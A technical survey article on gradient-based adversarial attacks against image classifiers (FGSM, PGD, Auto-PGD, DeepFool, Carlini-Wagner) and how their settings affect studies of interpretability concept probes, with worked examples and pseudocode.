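# Iterative adversarial examples and the robustness of concept probes

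## Adversarial examples, concept probes and the idea of testing one with the other

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. A concept probe is a small classifier trained to detect a human concept, such as "striped" or "red", in the numbers a neural network computes before producing its answer. Probes belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside such networks.

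Since about 2021, researchers have used adversarial examples to test concept probes. A probe can do well on ordinary photographs and still give odd readings on inputs designed to cause errors. When an attack changes a reading, the probe may have been detecting something other than its concept all along, or the attack may have changed the network's internal representation of the image and the reading correctly reflected that change. Sometimes both are true, and much of the difficulty of this research is telling them apart.

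### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, $x$, and computes a score for each possible label. It outputs the label with the highest score. If a photograph scores 4.1 for lemon, 2.6 for banana and 1.0 for tomato, the label is "lemon" and the margin (the score of the current label minus the highest score of any other) is 1.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the top score, and an attack must move the image across it to change the label.

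An adversarial attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$, so that the network receives $x + \delta$ instead. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case".

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers had demonstrated them against simple spam filters by 2004. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them in deep networks and coined the name, while another group independently arrived at a similar method. Szegedy's group altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had labelled correctly, until it labelled them all "ostrich". A sizeable fraction of the adversarial examples they made for one network also fooled others.

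The "worst-case" part of the definition matters because a model can withstand a great deal of random noise and still be very easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations computed for a particular classifier, with less than a tenth of the noise's spread, reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero.

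"Small" needs a measure, and two are common:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attack changes one pixel value by 3 and another by −4, the L2 norm is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. For the same perturbation it is 4.

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, and it ignores how many other values changed, as Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If each is on a scale from 0 to 1 and changes by 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the L-infinity norm of the change is about 0.03 and its L2 norm is about 12. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. The one-value change is therefore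 some thirty times larger than the whole-image change by L-infinity, but twelve times smaller by L2. Readers need to know which norm was used to interpret an attack's budget (written $\epsilon$), which is the largest perturbation it may use.

Some researchers look for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget, while others look for the smallest perturbation that works. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) takes the second approach and defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the image's predicted label.

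An attack also needs a goal, which can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as a success, or targeted, where only a label chosen in advance does. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) defines each goal as the set of outputs that count as a success. The targeted set lies inside the untargeted set, so the smallest targeted perturbation can never be smaller than the smallest untargeted one. Targeted attacks can still be the better choice for work on probes, even if they need a larger perturbation, because the experimenter knows beforehand which concepts should change. If an attack aims to turn a zebra into a leopard, for example, the image should become less "striped" and more "spotted" according to the probes. An untargeted attack may end at a label that shares most of its concepts with the old one, which leaves few changes for the probes to detect.

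Nearly all of this work assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at the answers. White-box access is a strong assumption for a real intruder, but NIST gives the main reason for studying it, which is that it shows how a system fares against the worst possible adversary. A researcher testing a probe already has this access, because reading a network's internal values requires it. It also lets the researcher calculate how a small change in each pixel value would raise or lower each score. An iterative attack uses that information to build its perturbation in steps, recomputing the model's response each time.

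### Activations and how to train a probe on them

A neural network computes its scores in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous one and passes the results on. The numbers that an intermediate layer produces for a given input are its activations, written $\phi(x)$ here. They are not labelled with what they represent, and there can be many of them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists a late layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with an output of 7 by 7 by 2,048 numbers, or 100,352 activations for each image.

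Alain and Bengio proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer to measure how well it could predict the image's label from that layer alone. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Training a probe changes only the probe's own weights, so it leaves the network unchanged, just as a thermometer should leave the temperature unchanged. They summed up the purpose of probes in the question "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?"

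A concept probe is trained to detect a human concept, which need not be one of the labels the network learned to give. To build one for "striped", a researcher collects images with stripes as positive examples and images without stripes as negative examples. These sets can be small. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trains each probe on 50 images of each kind. The researcher then runs every image through the trained network and records the activations $z = \phi(x)$ at one chosen layer. The probe is trained only on these lists of numbers and the matching yes-or-no answers.

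The usual way to fit it is logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each activation, collected in a list $v$, and one extra number $b$. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results together with $b$, and squeezes the total into a reading between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{striped}) = \sigma(v \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Take a toy layer with only two activations, $z = (1.5,\ 0.5)$, and a probe with $v = (2,\ -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. The total is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the probe reads "striped" with 88% confidence. Training means choosing $v$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, where $Z^+$ holds the activations of the positive examples and $Z^-$ those of the negative ones:

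$$\mathcal{L}(v, b) = -\frac{1}{|Z^+|}\sum_{z \in Z^+} \log \sigma(v \cdot z + b) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Z^-|}\sum_{z \in Z^-} \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(v \cdot z + b)\bigr)$$

A confident wrong reading adds a lot to this sum and a confident right one adds almost nothing.

Geometrically, each list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The points where $v \cdot z + b = 0$ form a flat surface, and the probe classifies points on one side as "striped" and points on the other as "not striped". The list $v$ points at right angles to the surface, toward the "striped" side. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call it a concept activation vector (CAV), and their method TCAV uses it to estimate how sensitive a label is to a concept.

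The last step is to measure the probe's accuracy on held-out images, which were not used in training. Accuracy on the training images is almost useless here because, with a hundred images and tens of thousands of activations, some flat surface will almost always separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random. On a held-out set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, guessing gives 50%, and any accuracy above that comes from something the probe learned that carries over to new images.

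### What people conclude from a good probe

When a linear probe can separate examples of a concept from unrelated examples, researchers usually "take this as evidence that the model has learned the concept", as Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) put it in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. Researchers also take the probe's vector $v$ to be the direction in which the network stores the concept. They prefer linear probes because a large, flexible probe might work out the answer itself from raw information in the activations, and its success would then be weak evidence that the network had learned the concept.

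That inference combines several separate claims. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the use of probes on language models, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech. He found that people take good performance as evidence of the quality of the representation, of how easily the information can be extracted, and sometimes of how the model does its own task. He objects mainly to the last of these. Researchers train the network and the probe separately, so a probe's good performance shows that the activations correlate with the concept, but not whether the network uses the concept. Poor performance is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the network may hold it in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

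Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that people also widely assume a CAV with high accuracy faithfully represents its target concept. But a probe for "striped" that detects grassland instead will score well if most of the striped things in the pictures are zebras standing in grass. Held-out images from the same collection will not expose the mistake, because the zebras in them are standing in grass too.

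### Three ways to attack a probe

A "striped" probe might be used to show whether a picture contains stripes or whether the network represents stripes. The two answers agree on ordinary photographs, but an adversarial example can make them differ. Suppose an attack adds an invisible perturbation to a photograph of a zebra, and the network now labels it "horse" while the "striped" reading falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The new reading is wrong about the picture, where the stripes are still visible, but it may be right about the network, since the loss of "striped" inside the network could be the reason for the label "horse".

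The probe can also be attacked. Together with the layers below it, it forms a complete classifier that maps pixels to "striped" or "not striped". This classifier has its own decision boundary, and there is no obvious reason why it should be harder to fool than the network the probe is attached to. Experimenters have used three designs, which differ in what they perturb and what they try to change.

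One approach is to attack the network's label and measure how the concept probe responds. The network and the probe both stay fixed, and the attack aims only to produce a wrong label, so any change in the probe's output is a side effect. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* (Poupart, Kerboua et al., 2024) does this on pictures of fruit and vegetables, with a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and records the probes' outputs as the attack proceeds. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses a similar design. Such experiments can show whether the probes' outputs change along with the label, and at which layers this begins.

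**Change the concept reading and keep the label.** Here the attack goes after the concepts directly. Sinha and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem, which in simplified notation, with $c(x)$ for the concept readings and $D$ for a measure of how much two sets of readings differ, is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\bigl(c(x),\, c(x + \delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x + \delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

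They apply it to concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to predict named concepts and compute the label from them, but the same formula works for a probe added afterwards. In their motivating case, a knee X-ray, the model's grade for disease severity stays the same while its reading for bone spurs rises sharply. A doctor who trusted the explanation might treat a problem the patient does not have. The design can show whether concept readings can change while the decision they are supposed to explain stays the same.

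Dankworth and colleagues combine the two goals in one scheme. They attach linear concept outputs to a trained network and attack a rule that links concepts to labels, such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". To break that rule, an attack has to turn off the "octagonal" output while the network still labels the image "stop sign". To break the rule "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", it has to change the label while keeping both concept outputs on. If the rule contains no concepts, the scheme reduces to an ordinary attack on the label.

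In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) point out that a concept method has four inputs: the model, the positive examples, the negative examples and whatever one wants to interpret. They perturb the positive examples, which define the concept. Each altered picture of stripes still looks like a picture of stripes, but its activations have moved towards those of unrelated images or of another concept, so a probe trained on the altered set learns a different direction. Security researchers would call this poisoning because it happens at training time, although it affects the probe's training and leaves the network unchanged. Perturbing the example set can spoil every reading taken with the resulting probe, not just the reading of one photograph. This design can reveal how heavily a probe's direction depends on fine details of the few dozen images that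 define its concept.

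## Attacks that take small gradient steps until the label changes

Designs that alter pixels usually find the perturbation by following the gradient of the network's loss. To compute the loss, the softmax function first turns the network's scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their total. The lemon photograph's scores of 4.1, 2.6 and 1.0 become probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss $J(x, y)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label $y$. It is about 0.24 here and rises as the probability of "lemon" falls. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

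### One large step, and why it often misses

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr)$$

The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Almost every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

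The argument behind the method starts from a linear score, $w \cdot x$. A perturbation adds $w \cdot \delta$ to it, and under an L-infinity budget the largest possible increase comes from $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. If there are $n$ pixel values and the weights have average size $m$, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore increases with $n$ even though the perturbation's L-infinity norm stays the same. For the earlier image of 150,528 values, with weights that all have size 0.001 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by about 4.7, three times the lemon's margin. Random noise does much less damage because changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01.

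For logistic regression, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss more than a single step of the fast gradient sign method. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) tested this attack on a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A deep network is not linear over that kind of distance, and the gradient describes it only at the starting image. Suppose that moving every pixel three brightness steps in the FGSM direction takes the margin from 1.5 down to −0.3, but the margin then rises again and reaches 0.9 at eight steps. A single jump of eight steps skips the adversarial examples and lands on a correctly labelled image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that such bending is common. The original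 image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. These findings fit poorly with linearity as an explanation of adversarial examples, although FGSM, which that explanation inspired, often works anyway.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the single-step attack on the network Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Even the smallest budgets roughly halved the network's accuracy. Raising the budget had almost no further effect until it reached 32 brightness steps out of 255. Accuracy fell to nearly zero only at 128, where people could not recognise the images either.

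### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues proposed the obvious repair, which is to take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat. This is the Basic Iterative Method (BIM):

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Bigl\{x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The step size $\alpha$ is how far each pixel value moves in one step. Clipping limits each value's total change to a budget of $\epsilon$ and keeps the value within the valid brightness range. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 can rise to at most 108, but it can come back down if the gradient changes sign. The experiments used steps of one brightness level and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, so a budget of 8 meant 10 steps. At budgets below 48, these small steps fooled the network more often than the single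 large step.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also tests a targeted version, which computes the loss for a chosen wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers it. For each image, the target is the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, to avoid uninteresting errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

Most researchers now use the version called projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) described an attack as a search for the highest loss within the budget, and started that search from random points inside it. "Projection" means moving a point that has left the budget to the nearest point inside. For the L-infinity norm, this is the same as clipping, and for the L2 norm, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is $\epsilon$.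 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start, so running both adds little.

Here is untargeted PGD under an L-infinity budget, with a label check at each step:

```
input: image x, correct label y, budget ε, step size α, step limit T
δ ← random values between −ε and ε        (BIM: δ ← 0)
clip x + δ to the valid pixel range
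best ← none
for t = 1 to T:
    g ← gradient of J(x + δ, y) with respect to the pixels
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    clip every value of δ to between −ε and ε
    clip x + δ to the valid pixel range
    if label(x + δ) ≠ y:
        if this is the first wrong label: record t
        if the rule is "stop at the first wrong label": return x + δ
        if J(x + δ, y) is the highest loss so far with a wrong label:
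            best ← x + δ
return best                               (none means the attack failed)
```

Anyone who reads a probe during the attack has to take the baseline reading from the untouched photograph, because the random start adds noise to the first image in the run.

PGD also finds different perturbations from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses were all very similar, which they took as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to each other. For a study of activations, this distance matters more than the similar losses, because two equally successful runs on one photograph may change the activations differently. A probe reading from a single run may therefore partly reflect where that run began.

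### Stopping at the first wrong label or using every step

Many attacks don't stop when the label changes. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, always performs all $T$ steps. The label usually changes early. Against an undefended ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, the median image needed three steps, so the other 17 steps of a 20-step run on such an image only make an existing error worse.

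Continuing the attack after the label changes only wastes computing time for someone counting wrong labels, but it gives someone studying activations a different image. The cross-entropy loss keeps rising after the label changes and is highest when the network assigns all its probability to wrong labels. Suppose a zebra photograph scores 5.0 for zebra and 5.1 for horse after three steps, and −2 for zebra and 11 for horse after twenty. The label is "horse" both times, but considering only those two labels, the network gives "zebra" a 48% probability after three steps and almost none after twenty.

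If the attack stops as soon as the label changes from "zebra" to "horse", the image is just past the decision boundary. A very small change in the late activations may have been enough to get it there, and most of what the network computed for "zebra" could still be present. If the attack runs every step, the final image needs late activations that strongly favour "horse". A good "striped" probe might read 0.8 on the first image and 0.05 on the second, so a researcher who had only one of them would report either that the concept survived the attack or that the attack removed it. The right rule depends on what the researcher wants to study. Stopping early shows how little has to change to cause an error, while running every step shows what a confident error looks like inside the network but may push activations into regions where the probe had no training examples.

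Images just past the boundary can also lose their new label when saved, because an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every pixel value. *PGD-Imp* (2024), an attack designed to be hard to see, stops as soon as the label changes but begins checking only once the perturbation is large enough to survive rounding. An experimenter who stores attacked images and reads the probe later should check that the loaded images are still misclassified.

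*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) describes a version of PGD that continues for $\tau$ steps after the first wrong label. Setting $\tau$ to zero stops the attack at the first error, and setting it to the step limit gives ordinary PGD. The paper uses this method to make milder examples for training networks, but researchers could also vary $\tau$ to measure how probe readings change with distance past the boundary.

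The stopping rule also affects the size of the perturbation. If each step is a quarter of the budget, an attack that starts from zero and changes the label in three steps can use at most three quarters of the budget, while one that takes ten steps can use all of it. Comparing two photographs at their first wrong label may therefore mean comparing a small perturbation with a large one. Saving the whole path avoids having to choose a stopping point. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this for 3,000 clothing images per network, running every attack for 20 steps and noting the step where the label first changed.

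At least one concept study leaves its stopping rule unclear. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* describes BIM as stepping until the network mislabels the image, but its attacks come from the Torchattacks library, and its experimental set-up does not give the step size, the number of steps or the budget. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the library's PGD code returned the last image of the run. A reader cannot tell from the study's description whether the activations came from borderline or confident errors.

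### Attacks that fail without warning

A failed attack usually raises no error. The network keeps giving the correct label and looks robust, and a concept probe attached to it looks stable, but both results may be due to a fault in the attack.

An attack can fail because its steps are too few or too small to reach the edge of its budget. Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluation of a defence that combined several networks. The earlier evaluation had used 10 steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, so an attack starting from the original image could move at most 0.030. That attack left 48% of the images correctly labelled, while an attack with 100 steps left none.

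They also found a fault they called "silent success". The attack finds an adversarial example, steps past it, and returns a final image that the network labels correctly. The PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all had this fault at the time. It affected 23% of the images in the original evaluation of one defence. The fix is to keep the best image found so far, as the pseudocode does.

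Flat gradients are harder to notice. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the score for label $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. If the network is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the computer rounds the result to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image stays where it is. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a network with 81.3% accuracy on ordinary images. A cross-entropy attack lowered that only to 79.7%, because nearly all its gradients were zero. An attack with a different loss took it to 41.2%.

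Some defences deprive the attacker of a useful gradient by including an operation that has no gradient, or by adding fresh randomness on every run. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on such effects. An attacker can respond by replacing the operation with a smooth approximation, or by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

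Carlini and colleagues recommend several easy checks that an attack is working. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, and larger budgets should fool the network more often. With an unlimited budget, every attack should eventually succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any photograph solid grey, so if the network still does better than guessing at that budget, the attack is broken.

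A smooth loss curve is limited evidence of robustness. Durgule found that networks with similar average loss curves differed substantially in how often they withstood the attack. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished these networks better. He tested one small network design on one set of clothing images, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

### Auto-PGD and the suites in current use

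A fixed step size is a compromise, since large steps explore the budget quickly but overshoot, and small ones settle on a nearby peak. Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and halves it when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of steps. If that is 100, the algorithm reviews its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these holds:

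- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last review, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the early steps.

Croce and Hein added a new loss to deal with flat gradients. For the untargeted version, with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ as the highest and third-highest scores, it is

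$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

While the label is correct, the numerator is the margin. The lemon's scores give −1.5/3.1, or about −0.48, and multiplying all three scores by a thousand doesn't change the result.

The new loss seems to have helped more than the adaptive step. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks, but it lowered average accuracy only to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the fixed-step version that was most often the best. Changing Auto-PGD's loss to DLR brought the average down to 48.5%. Doldo and colleagues later found that PGD with a fixed step often matched or beat Auto-PGD. A fixed step is also better for a step-by-step probe study, because Auto-PGD jumps back to an earlier image whenever it halves its step, which would put breaks unrelated to the concept in a plot of probe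 readings.

Robustness evaluations in 2025 and 2026 still centre on AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, and on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the leaderboard's standard tool, and *Auto-ART* (2026) also treats the pair as the standardised evaluation. The suite combines four attacks:

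- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search limited to 5,000 queries per image.

A network counts as fooled on an image if any of the suite's four attacks succeeds. When the suite was released in 2020, it gave lower accuracy than previously published for 48 of 49 defended networks, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

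Papers should state their settings even when they use a standard attack suite. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran the suite on 1,024 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. As a result, it reports accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. The code can also affect results. *AttackBench* (2024) compared implementations under the same query limit and found errors that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) recommend using AttackBench to choose an implementation before starting an evaluation.

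AutoAttack is better suited to measuring a network's accuracy under attack than to studying probes. FAB returns images at or very near the decision boundary, while Auto-PGD keeps the image with the highest loss it can find, so a pooled set of attacked images mixes two different stopping points. Pintor and colleagues also note that the suite returns the original image when every attack fails. Anyone who averages probe readings over its output without checking the labels will therefore include those unchanged images.

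### What an experimenter has to report

Carlini and colleagues ask experimenters to report every setting of an attack and how they chose it. Durgule's study of clothing images shows how short a usable description of an attack can be.

| Setting | Durgule's choice | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Untargeted | Which concepts ought to change |
| Norm and budget | L-infinity, 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | The largest change to any pixel value |
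| Step size | A quarter of the budget | Whether the attack can reach the edge or overshoots |
| Step count | 20 | Whether the loss has levelled off |
| Start | Random | Which of many possible perturbations results |
| Restarts | One for recorded paths, three for accuracy | How hard the attack searched |
| Stopping rule | All 20 steps, with the first wrong label noted | How far past the boundary the image lies |
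| Inputs | Images the network labelled correctly beforehand | What the success rate is a percentage of |

A probe study should also report the attack's success rate and how the study handled images whose label never changed. Suppose an attack changes the label of 60 zebra photographs out of 100. The "striped" reading falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on those 60 and stays at 0.9 on the rest. The average over all 100 is 0.48, which matches neither group. Excluding the 40 failures gives an average of 0.2, but that covers only the photographs that were easiest to fool.

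It is better to report the images that changed label separately from those that did not, because the second group went through the same attack under the same budget and so provides a useful comparison. If the probe's score for "striped" falls just as far in that group, the change of label cannot explain the fall. A fall only in the images that changed label would show that the score and the label at least change together.

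## Attacks that look for the nearest misclassified input

Projected gradient descent starts from a budget and searches for the worst image inside it. Another family of attacks leaves the budget open and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x + \delta) \neq \text{label}(x)$$

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that finding the nearest misclassified input is harder than attacking within a fixed budget. If an attack exceeds a fixed budget, it can project the image back inside, but it can't project an image onto the region where the network gives a different label, because nobody has a formula for that region.

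The attack gives a distance for every image, so one run is enough to calculate the network's accuracy at any budget. If four photographs need perturbations of at least 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 to be misclassified, the network's accuracy under attack is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1.0.

### DeepFool

The problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier with two labels. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one label where $f$ is positive and the other where it is negative. A perturbation changes $f$ by $w \cdot \delta$. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points straight along $w$, or straight against it, changes $f$ the most, by $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$. Bringing $f$ to zero therefore takes a length of at least $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$, and the perturbation that achieves this is

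$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (2, 1)$, then $f(x)$ and the length of $w$ are both 5. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is therefore 1, and adding $\delta = (-0.6, -0.8)$ to $x$ moves it exactly onto the boundary.

A deep network isn't linear, but DeepFool approximates it as linear around the current image. It takes the step above with the gradient of $f$ in place of $w$, then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero.

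Newton's method can approach the boundary without crossing it. For example, if an image has a single value of 2 and the classifier is $f(x) = x^2 - 2$, the boundary is at about 1.4142. The first step moves the value to 1.5 and the second to 1.4167, and every later step also stops slightly short. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$ in the original experiments. After two steps the total is 0.583, and the extra 2% increases it to 0.595, which moves the value past the boundary to 1.405.

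A network with many labels has a boundary with each of them. For every label $k$ other than the current label $y$, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary as

$$d_k = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|_2}$$

and steps towards the closest one. The lemon photograph from earlier trails by 1.5 points for "banana" and 3.1 for "tomato". If the gradient differences have lengths of 0.5 and 2, the banana boundary is 3.0 away and the tomato boundary only 1.55. DeepFool heads for "tomato", even though "banana" has the second-highest score. It makes this choice again at every step, so an experimenter who needs a particular wrong label can't use the standard version.

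The DeepFool code in the CleverHans library shows exactly when the attack ends. In simplified form, with its default settings:

```
original ← label(x);  r ← 0;  x_adv ← x;  i ← 0
while label(x_adv) = original and i < 50:
    for each of the nine best-scoring other labels k:
        w_k ← gradient of (score_k − score_original) at x_adv
        d_k ← (|score_k − score_original| + 0.00001) / ‖w_k‖
    k ← the label with the smallest d_k
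    r ← r + d_k · w_k / ‖w_k‖
    x_adv ← clip x + r to the valid pixel range
    i ← i + 1
return x + 1.02 · r, clipped to the valid pixel range
```

The loop ends when the label changes or after 50 steps, and it doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. The function applies the 2% overshoot after the loop and returns an image even if all 50 steps failed, so the caller still has to check the label. The code compares each new label with the network's original prediction, not the correct label. If the network already mislabels a photograph, the attack will move it away from that wrong label, possibly to the correct one.

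Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image. On one network per dataset, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% on MNIST, 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.19% on ImageNet, compared with 100%, 12% and 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took roughly four to ten times as long, but still only about a second per image or less. The penalty method that Szegedy's group used in 2013 found perturbations of nearly the same size as DeepFool's on the CIFAR-10 network, but took over 50 seconds per image.

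The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method used one perturbation size for all images, large enough to make the classifier mislabel 90% of them, so images that needed only a small perturbation received a far larger one. The experiment also measured perturbations in L2, although the fast gradient sign method is designed for L-infinity.

### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

DeepFool stops at the first wrong label and makes no attempt to improve on it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the perturbation and the change of label into one quantity to minimise:

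$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + \delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the target label. With $\kappa = 0$, $g$ is the number of points by which the target trails the best other label, and it is zero once the target leads. After that, only shrinking the perturbation can reduce the total. With a larger $\kappa$, $g$ keeps falling until the target leads by $\kappa$ points. Like the $\tau$ extra steps in the PGD variant described earlier, $\kappa$ controls how far past the boundary the image ends up.

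The constant $c$ sets the weight of misclassification relative to distance. If it is too small, the attack keeps the perturbation tiny and never changes the label. If it is too large, the first steps move towards the target regardless of distance, and the attack settles on a larger perturbation than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded, but less efficiently. The smallest $c$ that worked was usually best, so Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find it. They tried 20 values and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target, whereas DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps.

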